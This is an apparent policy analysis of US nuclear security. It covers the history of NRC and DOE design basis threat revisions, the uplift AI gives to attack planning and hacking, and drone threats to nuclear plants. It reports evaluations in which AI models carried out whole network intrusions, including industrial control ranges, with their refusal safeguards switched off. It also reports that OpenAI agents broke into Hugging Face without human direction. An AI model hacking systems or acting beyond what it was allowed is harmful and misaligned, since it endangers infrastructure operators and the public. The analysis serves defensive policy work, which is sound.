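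These arguments do not explain every difference. DOE's sabotage-only DBT also included weapons that the NRC's staff had considered and dropped. *GAO Report*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), objected that two NRC-regulated fuel plants held the same kind of material as DOE's weapons sites but prepared for fewer attackers with less lethal weapons.

On 11 September 2001, DOE was working to a DBT from 1999. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) reports that DOE sites raised their alert level within hours of the attacks, adding guards and vehicle checks. Officials realised almost immediately that the 1999 DBT was obsolete, but they did not replace it until 20 May 2003.

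The delay was partly because DOE traditionally based its DBT on the Postulated Threat, an assessment by intelligence and security agencies of who might attack nuclear weapons sites. The agencies planned to finish a new one by April 2002 but released it nine months late, in January 2003. They had other urgent work after the attacks, and they argued sharply over how large a future attack might be and what it would take to defend against it. DOE wrote three drafts of its own DBT while it waited, and a fourth once it had the assessment. Its policy process required the offices that ran the sites to comment and reach a consensus, which many officials found laborious. In the meantime, the sites only had to be able to defeat the attackers described in the 1999 DBT.

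Money also affected the new DBT. Some officials called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford. In most cases it was smaller than the threat in the intelligence assessment. DOE planned for a force near the lower end of the agencies' range only for sites and operations that handled actual weapons. It defended the difference by citing its own experts' view of the most credible near-term threats. However, an earlier DOE analysis had found that political and budget pressures also seemed to have influenced the number of attackers in previous DBTs.

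DOE told its sites to meet the 2003 DBT by the end of fiscal year 2006, which GAO thought unrealistic for some of them. Headquarters had issued its guidance months late, and most sites had not finished the vulnerability assessments they needed to work out what to buy, so their budget requests were poor. The Energy Secretary had not decided which sites needed a stricter and more expensive form of protection against attackers who might assemble a crude nuclear device at the site. Some sites estimated they would need up to five years even with enough money.

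DOE replaced its design basis threat (DBT) before sites could finish preparing for it. GAO reported that by May 2004 the department had agreed to re-examine the year-old DBT. According to GAO, DOE issued a new one in October 2004 and set a deadline of October 2008. POGO then obtained an unreleased GAO briefing and said it showed that fewer than half of 11 weapons sites would be ready in time. DOE revised the policy again on 29 November 2005.

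On 12 August 2008, two months before the deadline, the Department of Energy's *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008) replaced the DBT policy. The order is secret. POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008) relied on unnamed sources for its claim that requirements would vary between sites and fall at some. The trade reporter George Lobsenz independently confirmed the new policy and thought it was designed to allow lower requirements where DOE judged the threat less severe. DOE recertified the order in 2011 and replaced it in 2016 with one that restored the name "design basis threat".

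### How long the revisions took

The table counts completed months from the event that led to each revision.

| Trigger | New threat imposed by order or policy | Upgrades due | Final public rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center bombing, February 1993 (NRC) | No separate order | 36 months | 18 months |
| September 11, 2001 (NRC) | 19 months | 37 months | 67 months |
| September 11, 2001 (DOE, 2003 DBT) | 20 months | 60 months, but DOE replaced the DBT first | None |
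| September 11, 2001 (DOE, 2004 DBT) | About 37 months | About 85 months, but DOE replaced the policy first | None |
| Energy Policy Act, August 2005 (NRC) | Mostly covered by the 2003 order | Already in place | 20 months |

The upgrade column matters most for plant safety. The 2007 rule came 67 months after the 2001 attacks, but by then the sites had been working to the stricter threat for two and a half years. Both of the NRC's completed cycles took about three years from the attack to the upgrades, although the agency used ordinary rulemaking in 1993 and orders after 2001. Orders saved little time overall because the NRC took 19 months to decide what to put in them, and operators then needed another 18 to plan, build and hire. Interim measures were much faster, taking hours at DOE and about five months at the NRC, but they came before either agency had decided what attacker the sites should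 be able to defeat.

If a capability became cheap over one year, attackers could use it for about two more years before the sites finished adapting, even if somebody used it in an attack immediately and the NRC began work the next day.

### Did any revision come before an attack?

The NRC's two major revisions and DOE's 2003 DBT all followed attacks on other kinds of target. The first DBT is a partial exception, because the NRC wrote it before terrorists had attacked any American reactor but modelled it on what they had done elsewhere.

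Cyber attack is a better candidate for a threat that the NRC anticipated. To explain why it added cyber attack to the 2007 rule, the NRC cited a forecast in a February 2003 national strategy that cyber threats would become more capable and more frequent. It also cited industry programmes already under way and the instruction from Congress, but no cyber attack on a nuclear plant.

However, the rule came late. The NRC had ordered operators to deal with cyber weaknesses in February 2002, and its 2003 DBT orders also mentioned the threat, so it said the new wording placed no extra burden on them. In 2008 it was still working on a separate, more detailed rule that would make operators submit cyber security plans. If the NRC anticipated the cyber threat, it did so in the February 2002 orders, which were part of a package of emergency measures issued after a physical attack with hijacked aircraft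 led it to reconsider security as a whole.

The 1988 contingency plans are a more modest example. The NRC thought a vehicle bomb was too unlikely to include in the DBT, but it had operators plan a response nearly five years before the World Trade Center bombing. It did not require them to build anything until after 1993.

The NRC had considered vehicle barriers in the 1970s, had a paper on attack by boat in 1991, and had received comments about multiple teams and insiders by 1994. It knew about each of these possibilities for nine to twenty years before it required operators to prepare for them, and in each case it acted only after a major attack in the United States. However, terrorists did not attack an American reactor during any of these delays. A list of revisions is also biased against the NRC, because it leaves out the capabilities that the NRC rejected and attackers never used.

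## How far does AI cut the cost of planning an attack and of hacking a facility?

Attackers have always needed people to study a guarded site, write a plan and, if the plan involves hacking, break into computers. AI models can now do some of that work. Security researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a tool raises an attacker's chance of success, or reduces the time, money or skill needed, compared with what was already available. The public evidence on planning is mostly expert opinion. On hacking, testers have measured what AI models can do only in simulated networks and laboratories, and they haven't compared attackers who had AI with attackers who didn't.

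### Planning

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes a joint project of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental research organisation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. The two organisations brought nuclear security experts and AI developers together in online meetings in July and October 2025, and consulted other experts individually and in groups. The project covered the theft of enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium to matter for a crude weapon, and sabotage that could harm people outside the site, but not attacks on AI systems that a plant uses. It included no experiment, so its findings are judgements about the models of 2025.

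Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three phases. The attackers first choose a facility (target selection), then write a detailed plan and acquire the skills it requires (planning and skill building), and finally carry out the attack (execution).

The experts generally agreed that AI would help most in the first two phases. A lot of information about civil nuclear plants is already public, in licence applications, environmental reviews and court cases, but there is too much of it, and it is too technical, for most attackers to draw useful conclusions unaided. A model could combine these scattered records, add what is known about other plants of the same design, and make informed guesses about redacted passages. The experts thought even a less capable group might gain a lot from this. They expected it to help attackers choose a weak target and prepare faster, and thought it less likely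 to produce new kinds of attack.

Some of the experts doubted how much of this was new, since older software could already sift large amounts of data. Even with a better plan, attackers still need weapons and people willing to use them, and Lackner and Kara point out that they would probably still need physical access to finish an attack on the highest-risk sites.

The Frontier Model Forum paid for the meetings, and one of the conclusions is that responsibility for reducing the risk will fall disproportionately on the nuclear side. This conclusion is convenient for AI developers, but the main argument for it is sound. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone can download these open-weight models and disable their safeguards. Companies that keep their models closed therefore cannot prevent misuse on their own.

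Better knowledge matters because it saves attackers time on site. In the invented example used earlier to explain delay, the expected team had 9 minutes of work left when the alarm sounded, and the guards arrived 7 minutes after it. If the same team, with the same tools, saves one minute because it knows exactly where to go, the chance that the guards arrive in time falls from 84% to 69%, and the effectiveness of the whole system falls from 0.61 to 0.50. If the team saves two minutes, the chance falls to 50% and the effectiveness to 0.36.

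However, operators must already assume that attackers know enough about the plant to find the equipment that matters, and that an insider may be helping them. A site that can defeat such a team should be only slightly less secure if a real group gets the same knowledge from a model. AI planning help therefore mainly increases the number of groups that could match the DBT. The DBT itself would become too weak if AI let attackers learn more than the restricted documents assume. AI could also expose a mistake in a site's own analysis. Lackner and Kara are concerned that a model might find assumptions in a plant's published safety and security studies that nobody had examined.

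The choice of target could matter more than a minute saved at any one site. Suppose nine sites would each defeat a certain attack 90% of the time and a tenth would defeat it 60% of the time. A group that picks a site at random succeeds 13% of the time, while a group that can identify the weak site succeeds 40% of the time. The benefit of choosing a target should be smaller among American reactors, because they all have to meet the same DBT.

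Planning also gives the police a chance to discover a plot. Plotters may have to visit the site, question an employee or recruit a specialist, and a group that can get the same information from an AI model can be smaller and attract less attention. In the simple model of detection used earlier, where each member has a 5% chance of giving the plot away, cutting a group from eight people to six raises its chance of staying hidden from 66% to 74%. This is a modest gain, and the true figure is unknown. Plotters who use a company's hosted model could even become easier to detect, because the company may notice their questions.

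AI can also help attackers deceive staff. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to forecast threats to the country's civil nuclear sector. The resulting report, *Threats & Risks to the United Kingdom's Civil Nuclear Sector* (Benjamin and Hoff, 2025), cites experiments in which people clicked on links in AI-written phishing emails significantly more often than on those in human-written ones. These experiments measured uplift for a single step, which is common to most hacking and not specific to nuclear sites. Benjamin and Hoff also expected that faked video and audio might help an impostor get through job interviews and background checks. They considered the sector's existing measures against insiders, such as vetting and a rule that staff work in pairs, to be effective.

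*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a DOE nuclear weapons laboratory, argues more broadly that creating a serious threat used to take expensive talent, materials or time, and that AI reduces the need for all three. In its code-breaking example, a team of human experts might spend a million dollars developing one long-shot idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. The paper concedes that AI does not yet appear to let small groups seriously threaten a whole society.

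Their reasoning depends on being able to fail many times. Making a thousand attempts, each with a low chance of success, is worthwhile only if somebody can check each result easily and a failed attempt does no harm to the person making it. In an armed assault, the attackers get one attempt and will probably die or go to prison if it fails. Hacking is much closer to the code-breaking example.

### What US rules require against hackers

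The NRC added cyber attack to the public DBT in 2007 and issued a separate rule in 2009, 10 CFR 73.54, on what power reactors must do about it. The 2009 rule began as a few paragraphs in a general security rule that the NRC proposed in October 2006 (Federal Register, 2021). Operators must provide "high assurance" that their computer defences are adequate against any cyber attack within the DBT (eCFR). The 2009 rule covers digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, according to the NRC's internal auditor (NRC OIG, 2026). Each operator must have a cyber security plan that the NRC has approved.

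The legal standard of protection therefore depends on a DBT whose public text covers cyber attacks in three words. The NRC's 2002 and 2003 orders gave operators more detail, including a warning about access through modems.

In a design basis threat, a regulator can set the size of an armed assault by limiting the number of attackers and the weight each one carries. The size of a cyber attack is harder to set. The nearest equivalents for a hacker are skill, working time, initial access, and knowledge of the target systems. AI makes skill and working time much easier to obtain. It helps less with access, and its effect on knowledge of a particular plant is uncertain.

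Developers of new types of reactor can choose a different rule. eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* scales a plant's cyber security programme to the possible consequences of an attack, and requires "reasonable" rather than "high" assurance. It also sets the DBT as the upper limit. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), released on 23 June alongside the proposed security rule, include revised cyber guides for existing reactors and new types.

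### What the hacking tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success on "The Last Ones", a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

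A newer version of Claude Mythos completed the 32-step AISI hack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* dates that result to 13 May.

The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find on the earlier ranges, but not on this one. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

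| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended office network) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened office network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
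| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model cut both by more than 60%. Both models tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its ranges before.

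The institute did not say what a human team would have charged, but Generous and colleagues put an expert's pay at $20,000 a month, or about $125 an hour. At that rate, the 20 hours a person would need for The Last Ones would cost $2,500, about 15 times what GPT-6.2 Astra cost on a considerably harder network. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of the people who set up the test and the software that ran the model, but it still suggests a large saving on skilled labour.

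The conditions of the test limit what it can show about a real target. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other limits. The network had automated defences, but nobody was watching it and responding to the attack. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold but no passwords would. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. But the models had no internet access, and the institute thinks they can probably do more than the test showed.

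The lack of live defenders matters most for nuclear plants, because their protection depends on detecting and responding to an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. GPT-6 Astra's average success at finding and exploiting software flaws was 100%, up from 85% for the older model, but its score for evading detection was almost unchanged, at 52% compared with 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets, so targets described as "hardened" evidently vary widely in difficulty.

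OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level on its own scale. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy result supports the second criterion. The first would matter more to a power plant operator, but a test on a simulated office network cannot demonstrate it.

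Safeguards on the leading models give defenders some time, but probably not much. *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, published by The Decoder, puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, based on analysis by the AI Security Institute. If the same gap applied to the Zero Energy result of November 2026, people could download an equally capable model between March and June 2027. These dates are only a guess, because the institute warned that its figures are not a forecast of whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps. The NCSC, which had earlier forecast the effect of AI on cyber threats up to 2027, considered it highly likely that AI tools would give more groups, including non-state groups, the ability to break into computers.

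### Industrial control systems

Power plants, waterworks and factories use computers to run pumps, valves and motors. Engineers call these systems operational technology. Attacks on these systems can do physical damage, but the equipment and protocols are often unfamiliar to hackers who are used to office networks.

The institute's Cooling Tower range imitates such a system. Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so the result provided little evidence about its ability with industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

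In October 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen reported stronger results from its own industrial laboratory, which it had isolated from outside networks. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models achieved every objective in eight scenarios. They found their way around unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised outer boundary, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. As with Zero Energy, the attackers began with some access. A laboratory also has no operators trying to keep a process running safely during an attack.

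Sixteen minutes gives defenders little time to respond, even if the attack itself is an old one. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* reports the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's view that the new AI attack tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. If so, defences that remove access should still work, but those that rely on a person to read an alert and decide what to do have less time. Operators of industrial systems also often cannot install a software update within days of learning about a flaw. They may have more flaws to fix, too, since Geller (2026) reported that AI found widespread vulnerabilities in connected devices faster and more cheaply than people could.

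A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that if attackers and defenders have similar AI tools, the advantage will go to the side that is better at what people can still add. Its examples were niche skills, operations that combine hacking with physical effects, and insiders. The industrial tests weaken the example of combined operations, because the models moved equipment without a specialist's help. The argument about insiders still holds, because a model can give an outsider an employee's access only if it can deceive or recruit someone.

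### The UK forecasts so far

In forecasts written for ONR in February 2025, Benjamin and Hoff expected more connected systems, espionage, more capable ransomware and convincing fakes by 2026. By 2027 they expected "universal" malware for industrial systems, which attackers could adapt to many sites with small changes to the code. They based this on a trend since Stuxnet, which became known in 2010 and was designed for one site and one technology. Later tools were more modular, and by 2024 attackers could aim FrostyGoop at new targets by editing a configuration file.

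The forecasts were right about the direction but seem too cautious about AI. Benjamin and Hoff expected attackers to use it for better phishing, better-targeted ransomware and faster analysis of stolen plant data. In a separate entry on AI, they mostly warn operators about relying on it themselves, and describe universal AI as "too far in the future to influence dutyholders" (the British term for operators). They did not forecast that a model would carry out a whole intrusion unaided, which happened on a test range fourteen months later.

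Booz Allen's result also suggests another way to carry out the attacks feared from universal malware. An agent that can work out unfamiliar equipment as it goes may not need code written in advance to fit many sites. So far this is a laboratory finding and does not show that criminals or governments have used AI this way against a nuclear plant. The forecast that ransomware would remain the sector's most likely disruptive threat runs into 2027, so it is too early to judge.

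### From office networks to plant safety systems

A model that can take over an office network for $168 cannot necessarily cause a release of radiation for anything like that sum.

One obstacle for hackers is that nuclear operators generally keep the systems that protect the reactor separate from the office network and the internet. An intruder who controls every office computer would still need a way across, which may mean getting help from someone with access to the plant or its supplies. Zero Energy and the Booz Allen laboratory did not test this step at a nuclear plant. Benjamin and Hoff warned, though, that it is becoming harder to keep plant systems completely separate from outside networks as operators replace old equipment with standard, connected products.

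Many older reactors also use analogue equipment for some safety functions, and staff can shut a reactor down by hand. A hacker cannot remotely reprogram a relay or a manual switch. Plants differ in how much of this equipment they have, and newer designs tend to depend more on digital systems, so a regulator would have to assess this protection plant by plant.

Lack of site knowledge is the obstacle that AI seems most likely to reduce. To cause a release, attackers must disable everything in a target set, so they need to know how the plant's systems back one another up. Benjamin and Hoff cite the hacking group Xenotime as evidence that disruptive attacks on industrial systems take extensive research. They also expect AI to speed up analysis of stolen plant data, and standardised control systems to let attackers apply what they learn at one site to another. These expectations are informed opinion,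 and the public tests did not measure how long an AI-assisted group would need to understand a real reactor.

Hacking could be more useful to attackers who also physically assault the site. The experts in the VCDNP project mentioned attacking perimeter detection to support a physical assault. Alarms, cameras and door controls also resemble ordinary office technology more than a reactor's protection system does, so skills that AI models have shown on office networks may transfer to them more easily. However, the tests of those models have not included guards who could notice a failed camera and send someone to look. The NRC's cyber rule covers these security systems as well as safety systems.

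AI agents may also attack without a human directing them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Generous and colleagues had described this possibility as a blind spot in defence planning, which assumes that adversaries are states or groups of people. The words "a cyber attack" in the American DBT are broad enough to cover an attack by an AI agent. The IAEA's procedure suits such attacks less well, because officials begin by excluding adversaries who have neither the motive nor the intention to cause serious radiological harm. An agent could lack both and still disrupt a plant while pursuing some other goal, so the lack of them would be a poor reason to exclude it.

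### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of AI uplift against a protected facility. In such a test, two sets of teams would get the same public records, time and money, but only one set would get an AI model. Each team would plan an attack on the same realistic site, and security experts who did not know which teams had used AI would judge the plans. In a hacking version, teams would start outside the boundary of a replica of a plant's networks and face live defenders. The uplift would be the difference between the two sets' results.

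Full mock attacks could not provide enough cases to measure AI's effect. To show that AI had raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group. Each American site must hold a force-on-force exercise every three years, so the 65 sites that GAO counted in 2005 would take more than seven years to provide 160 exercises, and the AI models tested would be long out of date by then. Scoring written plans, or timing how long teams take to reach a plan of a given quality, would need fewer participants and no mock assault. The detailed results would probably have to stay secret, because a plan good enough to be worth scoring would also be useful to a real attacker.

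## What do drones, autonomy and swarms change?

Attackers would mostly use AI planning and hacking tools before they reach the site. Drones can do some of the work at the site, such as watching the guards, carrying equipment or delivering explosives. The NRC measures an attacking force largely by how many people are in it and what each can carry, so it has no obvious way to count a drone that watches or carries for them. How much this matters depends on whether each drone still needs its own pilot.

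### Piloted drones, autonomous drones and swarms

A person steers a piloted drone for the whole flight, usually by radio while watching live video from its camera. Farmers, film crews, police and hobbyists use them. In the war in Ukraine, both armies use enormous numbers of small piloted drones, many of which cost a few hundred dollars. *Unmanned Aerial Systems NRC Licensed Facilities* (Bowers, 2024), a presentation by the head of the NRC's reactor security branch, notes that many non-state groups also use commercial and recreational models for various tactical purposes. AI adds fairly little to piloted drones. Ordinary electronics already hold a consumer drone steady, so a beginner can fly one after a little practice, and low prices have done more than AI to spread them.

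An autonomous drone navigates or stays on its target without a radio link. The oldest method involves no AI. Someone enters coordinates, and the drone flies there by satellite navigation. Russia's long-range attack drones, which are based on an Iranian design, mainly work this way. In January 2018 attackers in Syria, probably rebels, also used this method to send 13 drones against two Russian bases. Russia said it stopped them all.

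AI software on board such drones can work out where they are by comparing the ground below with stored images, or keep them on a target that a pilot has already picked. Ukrainian units were using the target-tracking software by 2025, mostly for the last part of a flight. There is much less public evidence of drones that choose their own targets.

In a swarm, several drones coordinate with little or no human piloting. AI adds the most here because it does the coordinating that pilots would otherwise do by talking to each other. By September 2025, Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in combat more than 100 times, typically with three drones at once. The United States, China and other countries are developing larger swarms.

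Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another in flight, whereas twenty drones flying separate routes fixed in advance are a salvo. NTI warns of automated swarm attacks that overwhelm existing defences but gives no example, and no known incident at a nuclear site has involved a true swarm. This should not reassure a regulator much, because coordination is most useful against moving targets and a power plant is stationary. If the NRC waited for evidence of swarms, it could overlook the simpler salvo, which a non-state group launched in 2018.

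### Strikes on nuclear sites in wartime

On 14 February 2025, a drone hit the New Safe Confinement at Chernobyl, the arch that covers the reactor destroyed in the 1986 accident. IAEA staff at the site heard the explosion at 1:50 am and saw smoke and fire, according to the IAEA's *Update 275* (2025). Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. No radiation escaped, but after a visit in November the IAEA concluded that the arch had "lost its primary safety functions", according to *IAEA Raises Concerns About Safety at Chernobyl* (Davenport, 2026). The load-bearing structure and the monitoring systems had no permanent damage, and the IAEA expected further repairs in 2026.

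On 17 May 2026, a drone set fire to an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). One of the plant's four reactors lost outside power and ran on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) calls this the first known case of an operating commercial reactor losing outside power because of a military attack. Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026), the UAE's defence ministry said that three drones had entered the country and that it had intercepted the other two.

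IAEA head Rafael Grossi considered the attack on Barakah potentially more dangerous than the situation at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, because Barakah's reactors were running and Zaporizhzhia's had been shut down since late 2022. Hamad Alkaabi, a UAE nuclear official, said no system at the plant had failed. He added that an attack "is not a scenario you plan for every day" but "it's a reality now" (Witherspoon and Gregory, 2026, *Drone attack on UAE's Barakah more dangerous than Zaporizhzhia*). An IAEA team that spent eight days in the country later in the year praised the response and recommended making critical infrastructure more resilient and coordinating safety and security better.

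Nobody has settled who launched the drones. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Calls for Strengthened International Protection of Peaceful Nuclear Facilities* (2026) says they came from Iraqi territory, and an Agence France-Presse report in Space War, *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety": IAEA*, says the government blamed pro-Iran militants there. The United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*, a summary of an emergency Security Council meeting, instead calls the drones Iranian. The Arms Control Association found no independent verification of either account. The answer would matter to the NRC because its screening process drops capabilities that a foreign military is more likely to use than a terrorist group is, and a militia with state-supplied drones would be hard to assign to either category.

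Drones have also killed people who work at Zaporizhzhia. One killed a plant electrician on his way to work on 9 November 2026, according to *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (Katola, 2026). The IAEA did not name an attacker, while Russia's state nuclear company blamed Ukraine. In 2025, the plant told the IAEA that drones had targeted its training centre, just outside the perimeter, several times that year.

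These cases show that drones can reach nuclear sites and damage equipment there. They are weaker evidence about terrorism in the United States, because the attackers were fighting a war, apparently had military drones, and could launch from territory where no police were looking for them.

### What small groups have done

Small groups have a short record with drones, and none has damaged a nuclear plant. In July 2018, according to *Drones In Nuclear Security* in the newsletter securiosity, Greenpeace activists flew a drone dressed as Superman into the no-fly zone around the Bugey plant in France and crashed it into a building. The operator, EDF, said police had intercepted the drones and security was unaffected, but Greenpeace said the crash was deliberate and successful.

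Two years later, somebody modified a consumer drone, apparently to short-circuit an electricity substation in Pennsylvania, but it crashed on a nearby roof. The FBI and two other federal agencies assessed it as the first known case of a modified drone aimed at American energy infrastructure. Nobody has identified the operator.

In November 2024, the FBI arrested a man in Nashville whom prosecutors accused of planning to attack a substation with a drone carrying explosives. He had discussed the plan with people who were secretly working for the FBI. The case suggests that getting explosives and keeping the plan secret can be harder than getting the drone.

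An NRC analyst using the agency's usual factors would find that drones are easy to get everywhere and are used often abroad, mostly in wars. The domestic precedent would be only one failed attempt and one arrest, though the analyst could also count a stunt in an allied country. The screening process leaves such conflicts between factors to judgement.

### The 67 American reports

Since January 2024, American operators have had to report suspicious drone flights within four hours; reporting was previously voluntary. In October 2026 the NRC released its log of these reports in response to a freedom of information request. In *NRC Records*, Moltzen (2026) counted 67 reports from 28 sites in 17 states between February 2024 and March 2026. None identifies who was flying the drone, and the NRC lists every one as "Closed Unresolved". None of the flights is known to have been part of an attack.

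On 6 January 2025, guards at the River Bend nuclear plant in Louisiana reported seeing about five unlit, rectangular drones roughly 100 feet above the reactor building, then losing sight of them four minutes later. In December 2024, guards at Surry in Virginia reported at least eight drones in two waves over nearly two hours. Two or three days later, the control tower at a nearby army base confirmed one drone on radar.

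Other entries in the NRC's log are much less substantial. At the Clinton plant in Illinois, staff reported four or five drones two or three miles away. At Three Mile Island in February 2026, a contractor reported one drone, but neither the site's guards nor the state police who came to look could see it.

The dates are also a reason for caution. Thirty-three of the 67 reports fall between 3 December 2024 and 24 January 2025, about four a week, compared with about one every three weeks over the rest of the period. The cluster coincided with public alarm about drones over New Jersey and neighbouring states. Federal agencies said at the time that the sightings they had examined were a mixture of lawful drones, ordinary aircraft, helicopters and stars. Security officers are better observers than most people, but they were also watching the sky in the dark and more closely than usual.

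Bowers said in 2024 that flights over NRC-regulated sites were increasing, and that whenever the police had identified the operator, they had found no malicious purpose. This is weaker evidence about the operators they didn't identify, because a hobbyist who strays over a plant is probably much easier to trace than someone trying not to be caught. The 67 reports are best read as evidence that drones can fly over American plants and leave before anyone identifies their operators. They are not evidence that anyone is preparing an attack.

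### The NRC's 2019 decision

The NRC had considered drones before most of these incidents. According to the NRC's *Executive Summary for “Technical Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles”*, drones went through four of the five steps in its screening process. The fourth is a technical analysis of how attackers could use a capability against American nuclear facilities. The commissioners must direct staff to begin the fifth, in which staff collect the views of operators and others. The commissioners then decide whether to add the capability to the DBT.

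In 2017, the staff told the commissioners that it would evaluate drones. It finished an in-depth assessment that November and finished consulting other agencies in September 2018. In 2019, after the technical analysis, it decided not to go on to the fifth step.

They gave two reasons. First, they found no "risk-significant vulnerabilities" at power plants, or at fuel plants with weapons-usable material, that someone could exploit with drones to cause radiological sabotage or steal the material. Second, drone footage would be no more useful than what a knowledgeable insider could reveal, and the DBT already includes such an insider.

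Sandia National Laboratories worked on the classified technical analysis, according to the NRC's fact sheet *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2020). The fact sheet words the first finding more narrowly than the executive summary does, limiting it to "currently available commercial drones". The finding therefore needs to be reassessed as commercial drones improve.

The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the decision within days in *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* (2019). The paper concedes that a drone with a small payload would probably not do major damage to safety equipment by itself. But it argues that drones could help attackers on the ground by bringing in more equipment than they can carry, distracting the guards, and showing the attackers what is happening during the assault.

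This is a good objection to the NRC's second reason. An insider can tell attackers where a pump is and how many guards work at night, but he cannot tell them where each guard is standing now unless he is on shift and in contact with them. Equipment carried by drone also complicates the DBT's maximum weight that each attacker can carry. The classified analysis may have examined such combined attacks, but nobody outside the government can check whether it did, or how heavy a drone it assumed.

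DOE, by contrast, revised its DBT in response to an April 2019 warning from its inspector general, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The inspector general said that small drones were becoming easier to get and more capable, and recommended that the department update its security controls. The details of the revised DBT are classified, so the public does not know what DOE sites must now be able to stop.

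The two decisions may be consistent. DOE guards nuclear weapons, so a successful attack would have worse consequences. In December 2016, Congress had also authorized it to disable drones over some of its nuclear sites. Civil operators had no such power, so a DBT that included drones would have required them to defeat aircraft they could not legally shoot at.

The NRC has not publicly reversed its decision. Bowers said in 2024 that staff continually reassess whether drones create a significant vulnerability as the technology improves. He said they ask, among other things, how much the easily available models cost, who can get them, and what they can carry. The NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025), which replaced the 2020 fact sheet, omits the sentence about "no risk-significant vulnerabilities" and instead describes plants as robust, hardened structures with trained guards.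 The change might reflect new doubts, or it might just be an edit.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended plans to reduce security requirements in general, calling nuclear plants "among the most hardened and most well-protected industrial facilities in the country" (Camacho, 2026, *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*). The NRC's list of the major provisions in its June 2026 proposal includes no requirement for drone defences. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained that the agency had never required defences against attack by jets or drones. He counts drones with advanced military capabilities among the technologies making the threat worse (Lyman, 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*).

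### What happens when the number of drones grows

Suppose a defence stops each drone with probability s, and the attackers send n of them. If the outcomes are independent, then

P(at least one gets through) = 1 − sⁿ

A defence that stops 95% of drones works well against a single drone, but against 20, at least one would get through about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). To bring that down to 5%, the defence would have to stop 99.7% of drones. Even against three drones, the 95% defence would let at least one through about one time in seven, so the result at Barakah does not show that the UAE's air defences were poor.

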